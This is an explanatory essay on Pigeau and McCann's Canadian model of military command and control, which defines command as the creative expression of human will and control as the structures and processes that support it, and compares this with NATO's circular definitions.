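# Command as Creative Human Will, Control as Structures and Processes: The Canadian Model of Command and Control

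## Why two Canadian defence scientists redefined command and control

Command and control, or C2, is the military term for directing armed forces, which means deciding what they should do, telling them, and tracking whether they are doing it. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two scientists at a Canadian defence laboratory, developed the Canadian model, a theory of command and control, during the 1990s. They presented it to a military readership in *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), an article in the *Canadian Military Journal*.

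In the Canadian model, command is something people do out of their own creativity and will, and control is the structures and processes they build to help them do it. NATO, the alliance to which Canada belongs, instead defines both words as kinds of authority. The difference affects how much authority a military should give a new recruit and how much it can safely give a machine.

### The working vocabulary

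Suppose a colonel tells a captain to keep a mountain road open for aid convoys for the next ten days. That task and its purpose are the captain's mission. The captain is a commander, someone the armed forces have given legal authority over other people and their equipment and hold accountable for the result. The captain reports to the colonel, and several lieutenants report to the captain. This hierarchy is the chain of command.

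A captain with a hundred or so soldiers can do most of the thinking alone, but a general with twenty thousand needs a staff of officers who gather reports, draft plans, arrange supplies and turn the general's decisions into written orders, but do not lead the fighting units. O'Reilly traces this arrangement to Napoleon in *The Future of Command and Control in the Canadian Forces*, a Canadian Forces College paper. The French Revolution had produced armies larger than any before them, and to direct them Napoleon formed corps and divisions with staffs to support them.

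Much of what happens on the captain's road follows rules written beforehand. Rules of engagement set when soldiers may use force and how much, such as whether they may fire on a truck that fails to stop. Standard operating procedures are set drills for recurring tasks, such as searching a vehicle or calling for a medical helicopter. They save time and reduce mistakes because nobody has to work out the task afresh. Doctrine, which is broader, is the official teaching on how a force should organize itself and fight. Day explains in *The Right Tool for the Job*, another paper from the same college, that armies draw doctrine partly from the lessons of past operations and partly from academic theory.

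### A circle in the official definitions

Armed forces also use doctrine to define their terms, since officers from a dozen countries can work together only if they understand orders the same way. NATO keeps an official glossary for this purpose, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) reproduces its current entries for command and control. Command is the authority "vested in a member of the armed forces" to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organizations, or of organizations "not normally under their command", and it includes the responsibility for implementing orders or directives.

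The definitions of command and control are circular. If the definition of control replaces the word "control" in the definition of command, command becomes the authority to direct and coordinate military forces, and to exercise over them the authority that a commander exercises over part of what subordinate organizations do. This defines command by referring to a commander, who is a person who holds command. Substituting the other way makes control a partial authority held by someone who has the authority to direct, coordinate and control, so the definition of control includes the word itself.

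Pigeau and McCann called the definitions in the 1988 edition of the glossary circular. They also called them redundant because, in their view, the entry for "command and control" only restated the entry for "control" at greater length. American usage was circular too. Curts and Campbell (2006), in *Rethinking C2*, reproduce a 1994 US definition in which a commander performs command and control through people, equipment and procedures for, among other things, "controlling forces".

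The circularity does more harm for some purposes than for others. When a country lends a battalion to an allied general, somebody has to settle who may give it orders and who still promotes its soldiers. NATO has several terms for such arrangements, including full command, operational control and tactical command. Staff officers and lawyers can use "command" for the larger authority and "control" for a partial one without asking what commanding consists of. But a scientist who wants to find out whether a new headquarters or computer system improves command needs a description of what might improve. Legal authority doesn't provide one, because a good commander and a bad one of the same rank can hold exactly the same authority.

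NATO's specialists were still struggling to define the terms nearly two decades after the Canadian article. *Mapping of C2* (2020), a project outline from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) in Utrecht, repeats the complaint about circularity. It cites a sentence in NATO's joint doctrine saying that command and control are closely related and regularly used together but are not synonyms, which does not explain what either word means. The centre's staff also noted that NATO had only one agreed definition of the combined term. That definition, dating from June 2017, was in the glossary for communication and information systems but not in doctrine. In the companion *Conceptual Framework* (2020), the staff described the whole concept as "confusing and vague".

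### A year among commanders

In 1993, Pigeau and McCann took on the job of setting up a research programme on command and control (C2) at the Defence and Civil Institute of Environmental Medicine in Toronto. They spent the first year reading books and journals, consulting other researchers in Canada and abroad, and interviewing commanders from all the services. They also went to military conferences and sat in on meetings at the defence department offices that were developing C2 systems.

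In 1988 the defence analyst Greg Foster reviewed C2 theory and research, called it a "failed quest for a philosophy of command", and described its condition with words like "inchoate" and "diffuse". After their year of study, Pigeau and McCann agreed with him. Neither soldiers nor researchers agreed among themselves on what the basic terms meant. Practice also varied, even within one country. The Canadian Army endorsed mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to them, while the Canadian Air Force preferred centralized control with decentralized execution.

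The commanders had told Pigeau and McCann what they thought made missions succeed, which was more useful than a definition. Pigeau and McCann recall these conversations in their foreword to Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), a collection of research papers. (The foreword dates the start of the work to 1994, a year later than their own article does.) Researchers at the time were working almost entirely on better information and communication systems. Commanders valued such systems but thought they played a fairly small part in the success of their missions. They put more weight on leading and motivating people, coping with stress, taking responsibility, building trust, and knowing when to delegate.

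Pigeau and McCann do not state in either account how many commanders they interviewed or what they asked, and officers who have risen to command might tend to rate their own skills above technology. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that technology matters little, but better evidence that commanders thought the research left out a large part of their job.

The phrase "command and control" may have contributed to this. Pigeau and McCann believe that it arrived with information technology in the 1960s. Earlier military writers had simply discussed command, and before that, generalship. The Canadian military historian Alan English pointed them to their best example, an address on higher command in war that General Slim gave at the US Command and General Staff College in April 1952. Slim spoke at length about command and discussed headquarters and how to organize them, but he never used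 the word "control". English took this as good evidence that people before the computer age regarded command as the overarching activity.

One speech is weak evidence for a claim about a whole profession's vocabulary, and English made the point in private correspondence, not in a published study. The term's later history fits his account rather well, though. C2 became C3 when communications was added, and then C4ISR, which also covers computers, surveillance and reconnaissance. Nearly every new letter stood for a type of equipment or for what the equipment was supposed to collect. According to Day, developers rushed the latest technology into C2 equipment, and theorists then adjusted their theories in hindsight to justify the cost. The largest scientific conferences on the subject, whose annual American meeting drew about 120 papers, also dealt mainly with technology.

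Pigeau and McCann wanted research on the people instead, including awkward subjects such as creativity, emotion and trust. They called their programme the Human in Command. A NATO workshop of the same name brought military leaders and civilian scientists together in June 1998, and McCann and Pigeau published the papers as *The Human in Command* (2000).

### Starting from scratch

Pigeau and McCann discarded NATO's wording rather than trying to repair it, and built a new set of concepts, consistent with one another, to support a Canadian research programme. According to Curts and Campbell, the two scientists tried out their ideas at conferences in Canada in 1995, in Britain in 1996 and at the US Naval War College in 1999. In their 2002 article, they define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as "those structures and processes devised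 by command to enable it and to manage risk".

Structures and processes, in this sense, include nearly everything that others arranged for the captain in advance: the rules of engagement, the vehicle-search drill, the doctrine, and even the chain of command. Command is what the captain does when, on the third day, a landslide destroys the road and no procedure covers the situation.

Pigeau and McCann's definition of control contains the word "command". If that word is replaced with its own definition, control becomes the structures and processes that creative human will devises to enable itself and to manage risk. The result is clumsy but, unlike the NATO definitions, not circular, because the definition of command does not mention control. Pigeau and McCann intended the dependence to run one way. They grant that nobody can exercise command without control, but they hold that control has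 no meaning without command and should always be subordinate to it.

The new definitions have drawbacks. Creativity and will are hardly easier to define than authority, and an allied headquarters cannot use the definitions to determine who may give orders to whom. O'Reilly, who adopts them, notes that they differ greatly from traditional definitions, in which command is the authority granted to an individual and control is the method of exercising it. The Canadian model still includes authority, but as one of three things that together make a person capable of command.

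Pigeau and McCann base both definitions on the assumption that "only humans command". In a version from 2000, which O'Reilly quotes, they call it a "pivotal axiom" that every technology, doctrine and procedure must support. Their reasons are human inventiveness, motivation and acceptance of responsibility. They considered the assumption self-evident and were surprised at how little effort anyone had put into working out its implications for how armed forces organize themselves and choose their technology.

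Software can now do some of the filtering, ranking and planning that the model assigns to control, and the UK Ministry of Defence wants its command and control to be "artificial intelligence-enabled" under a concept that looks ahead to about 2030. If such software determines which reports reach a commander and which options the commander considers, control helps shape command, and a model that subordinates control to command needs to include an explanation of how this happens.

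## Control as structures and processes

Pigeau and McCann explain control before command because they think command is easier to understand once the reader knows what it is not. Besides the captain's rules, drills and doctrine, they count military law, policies, equipment and training programmes as control. Part of this list comes from NATO's 1988 entry for "command and control", which Curts and Campbell reproduce. In that entry, a commander works through an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. NATO treated these as the means of command and control together, while Pigeau and McCann assign them all to control.

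### Narrowing a problem, then acting on it

In the model, a structure is a framework of related objects or concepts that defines some larger thing. Pigeau and McCann's first example is a bridge. People who want to cross a gorge could tunnel under it, fly over it or walk around it. Once they choose a bridge, they no longer consider those options, and the remaining questions concern girders, cables and trusses. Similarly, an organization narrows the problem of supplying a product by dividing it among departments such as personnel, administration and production. The military examples include the order of battle, which lists a force's units and how they fit together, and databases that describe terrain.

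Pigeau and McCann say that structure reduces uncertainty, citing the psychologist W. R. Garner, whose 1962 book applied information theory to psychology. Information theory measures the uncertainty among N equally likely alternatives as log₂ N bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to settle on one. If the captain guarding the mountain road could send a convoy along any of 16 tracks, the uncertainty is 4 bits. If a map database marks 12 of the tracks as too weak for trucks, four remain and the uncertainty falls to 2 bits.

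Pigeau and McCann don't make this calculation, and the options in real missions aren't neatly listed or equally likely. But the calculation shows how much a structure reduces uncertainty. The danger is that uncertainty falls by the same 2 bits even if the database is wrong about the tracks.

A process is a set of regulated procedures that lets a structure do work. Rules of engagement and plans for operations are both processes. On the captain's road, the barrier, the sentries and their radio form a structure, and the vehicle-search drill is the process that makes it work as a checkpoint.

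The line between structures and processes is blurry. Day lists radios, computers and orders as structures, and software and doctrine as processes, but Pigeau and McCann call a terrain database a structure even though it is partly software. The classification matters little, since most working arrangements contain both.

Despite its name, the chain of command is a control structure. It narrows a problem by selecting the captain from all the people who might tell a lieutenant what to do. The psychologist Martin Taylor writes in *Powers of Perceptual Control* that such a hierarchy is useful because one commander can be in only one place and do only a few things at once, while subordinates can do different jobs in different places. But if the hierarchy is control, a force can fill every post in its chain of command and still have nobody commanding in the model's sense.

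### Control by feedback

Engineers usually mean something narrower by control. In cybernetic control, a device or a person compares a result with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. Pigeau and McCann's examples run from a household thermostat to a nuclear power station. The simplest version makes the action proportional to the error:

error = goal − result

action = k × error

The gain, k, sets how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose an artillery battery fires at a target 5,000 metres away, an observer reports where each shell lands, and the gunners correct their aim by 0.8 of the error. Suppose also that the guns respond exactly to each correction.

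| Round | Shell lands at | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 m | 400 m | add 320 m |
| 2 | 4,920 m | 80 m | add 64 m |
| 3 | 4,984 m | 16 m | add 13 m |

Each new error is (1 − k) times the old one, so here every round removes four fifths of the miss. The gunners don't need to know whether wind or a worn barrel made the first shell fall short. But feedback can also increase the error. With a gain of 2.5, the gunners would add 1,000 metres after the first miss, and the second shell would land 600 metres too far. They would then overcorrect again, and the third would land 900 metres short.

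Pigeau and McCann treat feedback control as a subset of military control. In the artillery battery, the feedback loop brings shells closer to the 5,000-metre mark, regardless of what is there. Somebody also had to choose the target, draw the map grid, decide who may speak to the gun crews and write the rule about firing near houses. These tasks are part of control, though they aren't feedback.

In an endnote, Pigeau and McCann mention a special type of cybernetic control called perceptual control theory, which William Powers set out in a 1973 book. In this theory the controller compares the goal with a perception:

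error = goal − perception

Taylor, who spent 35 years at the Toronto laboratory where the Canadian model began, explains that a controller has access to the outside world only through its perceptual signal. Suppose the artillery observer misjudges distance and sees every shell land 50 metres farther away than it does. The first shell lands at 4,600 metres but appears to land at 4,650, so the gunners add 280 metres instead of 320. The next lands at 4,880 and the one after that at 4,936, which the observer sees as 4,986. The reported error shrinks towards zero while the shells settle 50 metres short of the target. Firing more rounds won't reveal the mistake, because every report comes from the same observer.

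An outside observer can also be wrong about what a controller is trying to hold steady. Taylor describes a test for this, in which an experimenter disturbs something and sees whether the controller puts it back. In one version, a subject arranges coins in a secret pattern and the experimenter moves them one at a time. The experimenter may eventually predict every response correctly and still conclude that the pattern is a letter N when the subject wanted any zigzag. A headquarters could make the same kind of mistake about its own procedures, thinking that a reporting procedure keeps aid flowing along the captain's road when it actually keeps the number of reported trucks steady.

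In an endnote, Pigeau and McCann treat the difference between controlling outcomes and controlling perceptions as minor, since both depend on feedback. A theory of command and control should give the difference more attention, because senior commanders see most of a battle through other people's reports and instruments.

### How far control bends

Structures and processes also differ in rigidity. Pigeau and McCann put equipment and software at the rigid end of a scale, plans and rules of engagement in the middle, and organizational structure and doctrine at the somewhat more flexible end.

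Curts and Campbell reproduce a story that illustrates the rigid end. In 1996 John Fairfield, a US Air Force general, described an exercise in which staff could not produce the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft their missions. The licence for a commercial program had expired, and its maker had designed the program to stop working when that happened. The programmer who wrote the code had left the company, and the company could not get at the logic of the lockout. The air force eventually found the programmer through the phone book. If a paragraph of doctrine had gone out of date instead, the officers could have ignored it and sent the aircraft anyway.

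The scale covers how hard a structure or process is to bend, but not how long it takes to replace. *Command and Control Systems*, a Canadian Forces College paper from the late 1990s, reports that the combat software on Canadian warships was revised twice a year, partly to keep up with changes in tactics. The US Defense Department revised its policy much more slowly. According to Curts and Campbell, its only policy directive on command and control in the autumn of 2005 dated from 1971, and concerned a worldwide command system whose computer network the department had shut down in 1996. A revision appeared in January 2006. Curts and Campbell thought that American command and control had nevertheless been better in those ten years than ever before, and wondered whether the lack of a strong policy had helped.

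### What control costs

Pigeau and McCann warn that "control, once adopted, restricts flexibility". Adopting any structure or process excludes countless others, some of which may suit the problem better. For example, a force that has organized aid delivery around trucks has road maps, fuel tables and convoy drills. After a landslide, mules might work better, but these preparations don't cover their use.

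The British use of the telephone at the Battle of the Somme in 1916 is a larger example. *Command and Control Systems*, drawing on the military historian Martin van Creveld, describes how the British commander, Douglas Haig, tried to direct the battle centrally. His tactical commanders had orders to stay by the telephone, so they could not advance with their troops, and they had trouble coordinating with one another. The Germans knew the telephone's limits, and their doctrine allowed independent decisions. The Somme went badly for many reasons, but the comparison suggests that the order to stay by the telephone did more harm than the telephone itself.

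Control also carries assumptions about which resources, environments and adversaries are typical, as Pigeau and McCann note in another endnote. They argue that a more complex system, such as an air defence system, has more of these assumptions built into its design, and that it suits an operation only as far as the assumptions match the situation. The match is never exact, and they expect it to get worse as armed forces take on a wider range of operations.

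Day gives the example of a radio. Its designers must make assumptions about where soldiers will use it, and a set built for a clean, dry room may fail in a wet trench under enemy jamming. Other assumptions are harder to notice, such as that every user understands the difference between two frequency bands or has hands above a certain size. Day points out that control can increase the risk it was supposed to reduce when the assumptions are wrong.

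Day also argues that automating a process only makes it more inflexible, which seems too strong as a general rule. A program can store more alternatives than a drill card, and the warship software shows that engineers can update assumptions fairly often, which weakens Day's claim over a period of years. But until the next revision, a crew at sea still has to fight using the existing assumptions, which supports the claim over a period of weeks.

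Armed forces can also have too much control. Day, summarizing Pigeau and McCann's conference papers, distinguishes irrelevant control, which has outlived its purpose, from excessive control, which leaves people no room to make decisions and can take away their initiative. The 1971 directive is probably an example of irrelevant control.

The two scientists suggested several reasons why control accumulates. Soldiers prefer acting to appearing indecisive, and a procedure gives them something to do. Militaries had decades to elaborate procedures during the Cold War, and automation helped make up for cuts in manpower. Control is also easier to measure than command, so a headquarters can report how many procedures its people carried out, treat that number as evidence that the procedures work, and ask for more of them. These are plausible guesses, but Day cites no data that would test them.

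Tight control can still be the right choice. *Command and Control Systems* defends it for the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, arguing that hitting chosen targets and limiting the damage around them required close control of aircraft, time and space. It also concedes that the United States had far better command and control than Iraq, and that a more capable enemy might have created havoc.

### From efficiency to risk

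Pigeau and McCann revised their definition of control between 1995 and 2002. *Command and Control Systems* reports the 1995 version, in which control is a set of "pre-defined processes" operating within a "pre-defined structure" and meant to accomplish goals efficiently. Day traces a revised wording to a 1999 paper, in which control is the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. The 2002 article adds that control should enable command.

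The move from efficiency to risk changes what counts as good control. Sending every convoy down the shortest road at six each morning is efficient, but an ambusher can learn where to wait. Varying the route and the hour uses more fuel but makes it more likely that the aid arrives. The varied schedule is worse control by the 1995 definition and better control by the later one. Pigeau and McCann use "risk" to mean the chance that a mission will not reach a satisfactory solution. Day names some sources of that risk: people who don't follow procedures, unpredictable weather, and an adversary trying to make the mission fail. Engineers who design for efficiency can allow for the weather, but an adversary studies the design and adapts to it.

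The later wording adds the phrase "devised by command", so structures and processes count as control only if they come from somebody's command. The 1995 wording lacked this condition and would fit a company's payroll system, which runs pre-defined processes in a pre-defined structure without anyone needing to command. The later wording also drops "pre-defined", so it covers arrangements that people invent during a mission, such as a new convoy procedure after a landslide.

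The person who devises a structure or process need not be the commander who uses it. Pigeau and McCann say only that some person or group put in the time and effort, and that "algorithms do not set their own initial conditions". An engineer who designed a radio 20 years ago would qualify, though it is less clear who devised a rule that software has learned from data.

The 2002 definition added the words "to enable it", which require control to leave the captain able to command. Under the 1999 wording, which mentioned only risk, nobody would have had grounds to object if a headquarters reduced some risks by taking every choice away from the captain.

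### Whether anything falls outside control

A definition of control that covers rifles, laws and organization charts may be too broad to be useful. Pigeau and McCann raise part of this objection when they ask what is left for command, and they answer creativity and will. But the definition should also exclude things that are neither command nor control.

The definition excludes things that nobody devised, such as the landslide and the river beside the road, although a map that shows the river is control. An enemy roadblock is an obstacle for the captain, but it is control for the enemy, whose commanders devised it.

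Pigeau and McCann list military traditions, professional ethics and self-discipline among the mechanisms that keep command within bounds. Yet most traditions developed without anyone devising them, and self-discipline seems closer to will, which the model assigns to command. Unless "devised" also covers whatever a force chooses to maintain, some of these examples do not fit Pigeau and McCann's definition of control.

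The definition of control excludes some things, but very little inside an armed force, and a researcher who knows only that something counts as control can predict almost nothing about how it will behave. To predict that, the researcher has to ask how rigid it is and what situation its designers expected.

The definition also cannot sort people into those who command and those who are part of control. Pigeau and McCann name soldiers as an example of military structures, but also say that any soldier can command. Both statements can be true only if control is something a person does at a particular moment. A sentry who searches trucks by the drill is part of the checkpoint's control. When a truck arrives that the drill does not cover and the sentry works out what to do about it, the sentry is commanding.

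## Command as creativity and will

Pigeau and McCann count equipment, rules and even the chain of command as control, which leaves creativity and will as command. A sentry who has to work out what to do about an unfamiliar truck needs both, as does anyone who has to adapt or replace a procedure when the situation changes.

### Creativity

Pigeau and McCann consider creativity the most important requirement for command. A commander without it can only treat each new problem as an instance of an old one. A captain who lacked creativity would probably respond to the landslide only by requesting more trucks.

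The paper's definition of creativity, given in an endnote, comes from the American psychologist Donald MacKinnon, who in 1962 described it as a process that extends over time and has originality, adaptiveness and realization. An idea is original if it is new, adaptive if it addresses a problem, and realized when someone carries it through. The captain's idea of moving the aid by mule may be original. It is adaptive if mules can get past the slide, and it is realized when the captain finds the animals and sends them off loaded. A captain who has the idea but doesn't act on it has not been creative by this standard.

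MacKinnon, Edwards and Faris explain in their encyclopedia article *Creativity* that originality is always relative to a group. A thought can be new to the person who has it and familiar to everyone else. Armies have used mules for centuries, so the captain's plan is original only within a unit that has always used vehicles. Pigeau and McCann don't say which group they have in mind, but their examples, which include talking one's way through a checkpoint and finding another route home from work, suggest a low threshold for originality.

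The encyclopedia article sets a higher standard for creativity than the 1962 definition. It adds elegance, which requires a solution to look simple while tying together many complex elements, and transcendence, which requires it to change the conditions of human life, as the theories of Copernicus and Darwin did. Few captains would meet this standard. The 1962 definition better suits the Canadian model, in which creativity is an ordinary ability that every soldier has to some degree.

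Research on intelligence gives this view some support. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, creative work requires a certain, sometimes surprisingly low, level of intelligence, but above that level more intelligence does not make a person more creative. Among architects and research scientists, the correlation between intelligence and creativity was essentially zero, though partly because people in those groups varied little in either. Unlike a sentry, who may have only a minute, these professionals could also spend months on a problem.

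The time available matters because creative work often goes through several phases. A person prepares, concentrates on the problem, gets stuck, leaves it alone, has an insight and works it out. MacKinnon and colleagues note that these phases took years in Einstein's case but can take almost no time when a musician improvises. A sentry is closer to the musician, so has to do most of the preparation beforehand. Drills and training, which the model counts as control, therefore provide much of what a soldier improvises with.

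### Will

A person who can think of a solution may not make the effort. Pigeau and McCann therefore add will, which they describe as the ability to reach one's own decision and the determination to act on it despite opposition. Their short definition is "diligent purposefulness". They quote Lieutenant-General Raymond Crabbe, who thought will was the one characteristic of command that must always be present and described it as the resolve to see an action through despite obstacles.

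In the model, will requires motivation and opportunity. Pigeau and McCann illustrate motivation with a work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which employees do only what their written duties require. This effectively delays production even on a car assembly line, which has procedures for almost everything, because the procedures don't cover the many small problems that workers normally solve out of good will, such as a part arriving in the wrong bin. The control system still runs and the workers are as creative as before, but they are no longer willing to use their creativity to make up for the system's gaps.

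The workers have not entirely lost their will. The union has found an inventive way to put pressure on the employer, and its members are carrying it out with some determination. In the model's terms, they are commanding when they act for the union but only controlling when they work for the company. Whether someone is showing will therefore depends on which mission the observer has in mind, so a headquarters that sees its soldiers do the minimum should not conclude that they lack initiative.

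MacKinnon and colleagues report that creative work is inhibited by too little motivation, but also by enough to cause incapacitating anxiety. Fear of mistakes or disapproval also inhibits it, as does caring more about rewards than about the problem. An army that punishes every error may therefore make its members obedient but discourage them from offering ideas. Pigeau and McCann recommend motivating people in other ways, such as through decent living conditions, values worth serving and challenging work.

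Opportunity consists of resources and the freedom to use them. A captain who wants to hire mules but has no money lacks the resources, and one whose orders require trucks lacks the freedom. Either captain might be highly motivated and still unable to command in the full sense.

### Sorting acts into commanding and controlling

Pigeau and McCann also use their definitions to sort what people do into commanding and controlling.

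| Commanding | Controlling |
|---|---|
| Inventing a structure or process when the mission needs a new one | Keeping watch on structures and processes that are already running |
| Starting or stopping control, or deciding under what conditions it should start or stop | Carrying out procedures that somebody has already laid down |
| Changing a structure or process because the situation requires it | Adjusting a procedure in the ways that a plan already allows |

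Most real acts combine commanding and controlling. Firing a rifle begins with commanding, because the shooter has to decide whether the conditions are right, whether firing is safe, and whether to accept responsibility for a hit or a miss. If the shooter then keeps firing at the same target, watching where the rounds land and correcting the aim, that is controlling. When someone else tells the shooter exactly when to fire and when to stop, that person is commanding and the shooter is controlling.

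Formal planning also combines command and control. Canadian officers have an official procedure for choosing a course of action, and following it is control. But Pigeau and McCann point out that a person still has to start the procedure, think up the possible courses of action and choose the criteria for comparing them.

A person can give orders without commanding. Suppose a company commander sends an order to a platoon commander, who relays it word for word to a section sergeant. The platoon commander has the rank, the post and the right to be obeyed, but has added nothing and so is only controlling. Pigeau and McCann say commanding occurs only if someone along the chain interprets the order and adapts it to the situation before passing it down.

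This seems too strict. A platoon commander might study the ground, consider changes, reject them and pass on the original order. Another might pass on the same order without reading it properly. The first has made their own decision, which is part of what the model means by will, but the sergeant receives the same order from both. A researcher who counted altered orders would miss this difference, and would also credit a platoon commander who made a good order worse.

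Commanding does not require giving orders. Pigeau and McCann mention the pilot of a single-seat fighter and a soldier separated from the group. Neither has anyone to direct, but both can invent a way to continue the mission and persist with it. The NATO definition, which treats command as an authority to direct and coordinate forces, does not clearly cover such a pilot.

### Whether only commanders command

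Pigeau and McCann hold that command needs only creativity and will, so every member of a force is capable of it, from the newest recruit to the most senior general, though some have more talent for it than others. They call this arguably the most important and controversial implication of their definitions. They add that anyone can choose instead to act as an extension of a control system, and often should, because it is wasteful to reinvent a solution that already exists. They also base their argument that machines cannot command on creativity and will.

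The more usual view is that "command is what commanders do", as Friedman and Garard (2020) put it in *Clarifying Command*. Their main example is the American captain John Paul Jones, who raided the English harbour of Whitehaven in April 1778. His orders let him decide how best to distress the enemy, and he planned to set fire to the ships there. When the candles his crew had brought went out, they searched for another source of fire, found tar to feed it, and burned the ships. Friedman and Garard, both US Marine officers, credit Jones with the flexibility and authority to overcome the problem. Under the Canadian model, Jones would also get credit, but if the sailors thought of the tar themselves, they were commanding too.

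Bernd Horn, a Canadian colonel, takes a stricter view in the chapter on command in Horn and Walker's *The Military Leadership Handbook* (2008). In Horn's account, only people with a formal appointment can command, and they can command only their subordinates. Someone without one who influences peers, or even superiors, is showing leadership. Yet Horn also calls the expression of human will the essence of command, which is close to the Canadian definition.

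Some of this disagreement is about words, since Horn also wants juniors to use their initiative. But "leadership" and "command" don't cover the same cases. The doctrine Horn cites defines leadership as directing, motivating and enabling others, which leaves out the lone pilot. Calling the pilot's conduct command at least puts it in the same category as a general's, so a researcher could compare the two.

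In the Canadian model, anyone may show command behaviour, which raises the question of why armed forces appoint commanders at all. Pigeau and McCann answer that the position provides an opportunity to command, because the force officially encourages and expects command behaviour from whoever holds it. An appointment gives the commander a fixed place in the chain of command and authority over particular people and resources, so that somebody is likely to act when action is needed.

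A commander's position also comes with limits. Commanders must answer for how they use the opportunity it gives them, and may be creative only within legal and moral bounds. Some of these bounds apply to every member of the force, because anyone may have to improvise. Pigeau and McCann hope that a junior member who improvises will stay consistent with the commander's intent.

The wider view of command may have practical benefits. In *Principles for Change in the Post-Cold War Command and Control*, a study of the Canadian Forces, Sharpe and English (2002) recommended drawing on the creative potential of the people doing command-related work, which they expected to improve both results and morale. Whether it does depends on how much freedom a force can give its members without losing the ability to coordinate them.

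### The helicopters over Vietnam

Pigeau and McCann describe the dilemma of a force that has to both encourage creative command and control it. Unrestricted improvisation can quickly lead to chaos, but people lose the motivation to improvise if the organization controls everything.

The paper takes its example from van Creveld's history of the Vietnam War. An American company commander in a firefight might have the battalion commander supervising from a helicopter overhead, the brigade commander circling a thousand feet or so above that, and the division commander watching from a third helicopter higher still. Radios let them intervene in a fight that the company commander, a captain, was supposed to be running.

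The helicopter made it easy for a senior officer to watch the company commander on the ground and interfere. The company commander had the appointment and presumably the motivation, but much less opportunity than the post was meant to provide. This required no change to the chain of command or the doctrine. Pigeau and McCann see the same possibility in the common operating picture, a shared display of the battle. It is supposed to help juniors act on their own by showing them what everyone else is doing, but their seniors can see it too and could use it to interfere.

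Close supervision also takes up the supervisor's time. A division commander who is watching one company is not attending to the rest of the division. Friedman and Garard quote the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who thought the benefits of constant personal intervention were largely an illusion. A commander who intervenes takes over work that belongs to others, makes them less effective, and takes on more tasks than one person can complete.

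Pigeau and McCann do not conclude that micromanagement is always wrong, and van Creveld's scene does not show that the company would have done better alone. In Stouffer and Farley's collection, Horn describes situations in which giving subordinates wide freedom does not work. They may lack training or experience, as some soldiers in a coalition do, or a crisis may require an immediate decision from the top.

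An experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, shows how hard it is even to measure whether a force has the balance right. In the study, which Stewart (2009) describes in *Mission Command*, company commanders wrote their own orders in response to a battalion order, then reacted to two changes in the situation. Their battalion commanders said beforehand how they expected the company commanders to react, and afterwards judged that the reactions matched their intent in only 17 of 32 episodes.

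The researchers later discounted six of the 17 matches. In three of those six, the company commander made a substantially different decision, but the battalion commander accepted it as "thinking along the right lines". Stewart argues that the battalion commanders seem to have compared decisions with their own preferred solution instead of asking whether the decisions stayed within the broad limits of their intent. Some of the 15 mismatches might have passed that test. If so, decisions of the kind the Canadian model is meant to encourage were counted as failures. Training subordinates to decide exactly as their superiors would makes coordination easier, but Stewart warns that it can suppress their creativity.

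Stewart also observes that soldiers expect and prefer detailed instructions, especially when the risk is high, unless their training has taught them otherwise. Grounding the helicopters would have given the company commander more opportunity, but some company commanders might have radioed to ask what to do.

### Hard cases for the definition

Many grave military decisions involve nothing new. Suppose the rules of engagement allow sentries to fire on any vehicle that ignores two warnings and drives at the barrier. A truck does this, the captain orders the sentries to fire, and they kill the driver. The order was not original in any sense MacKinnon would recognize, but most people would call it an act of command.

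One reply is that, under the table's definitions, starting a control process is commanding even if the decision isn't novel, which is why the first rifle shot qualifies. But setting the conditions for starting is also commanding, while carrying out an existing procedure is controlling. If the rule settles the matter completely, the person who wrote it did the commanding months ago and the captain only carried it out. If the captain had to judge whether the driver had seen the warnings, the captain was commanding too. Whether the captain was commanding therefore depends on how much the rule left open, not on how grave the decision was.

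This is a reasonable way to divide the acts, but it stretches the word "creative" to cover ordinary judgment. It also leaves part of accountability unexplained. Pigeau and McCann say commanders must answer for their creative actions, but the captain must answer for the driver's death even if the order followed the rules exactly.

The definition of command ends with the words "necessary to accomplish the mission", which could mean that an unsuccessful effort is not command. If the captain's mules fall into the gorge, the plan also fails MacKinnon's test of adaptiveness, at least in its results.

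Pigeau and McCann probably don't mean that command exists only where missions succeed. They define the act of commanding as expressing will to accomplish the mission, which is a matter of aim. They also say that a mission may fail if command cannot do its job, for instance by not noticing a new pattern in the enemy's behaviour, which would make no sense if command required success. MacKinnon and colleagues distinguish the creative process from the creative product, so the captain may have gone through a creative process and still produced a bad plan. On this reading, the mule plan was command, though unsuccessful.

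The definition covers whether an act counts as command, not how well it is done, but it suggests what a researcher could measure: how many options a captain thinks of, how well they fit the problem, and how long the captain persists when the first option fails. A training programme might improve any of these.

The remaining objection to Pigeau and McCann's definition of military command is that it omits the legal right to command. They include authority instead as part of a person's capability to command. Guerrilla groups and cults support this choice, since they have commanders whom no government appointed and whose followers obey them for personal reasons. Simón Bolívar united disparate groups in South America in a revolution against Spain, which Spanish law did not authorize. In another endnote, Pigeau and McCann call the attacks of 11 September 2001 immoral but also "perfect examples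 of the creative expression of human will". Their definition therefore describes a human capacity and does not imply approval of how it is used.

It follows that a soldier who disobeys a lawful order and finds a clever way to accomplish the mission is commanding. Pigeau and McCann can reply that military law, professional ethics and discipline exist to restrain such people, but their model treats these restraints as part of control. The force may therefore court-martial the soldier without denying that the soldier commanded.

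Legal authority also obliges other people to obey, even at the risk of their lives, which creativity can't do. A sentry who gets opposite instructions from two officers has to go by legal authority, as NATO and Horn do in defining command, not by which officer has the better idea.

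## The claim that only humans command

In the Canadian model, an improvising sentry, a lone pilot and a guerrilla leader can all command, but a machine cannot. Pigeau and McCann gave three reasons for this in 2002. They argued that only humans think flexibly and inventively enough to solve complicated, unexpected problems on operations, accept responsibility on the scale that military success and failure demand, and have the dedication and drive to turn a satisfactory performance into an outstanding one.

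The two scientists offered no evidence for these claims, which hardly seemed to need any. They noted that operational commanders had often alluded to humans bearing the burden of command. Commanders know a lot about people under stress, but in 2002 none had worked with a machine that could plausibly have replaced a captain.

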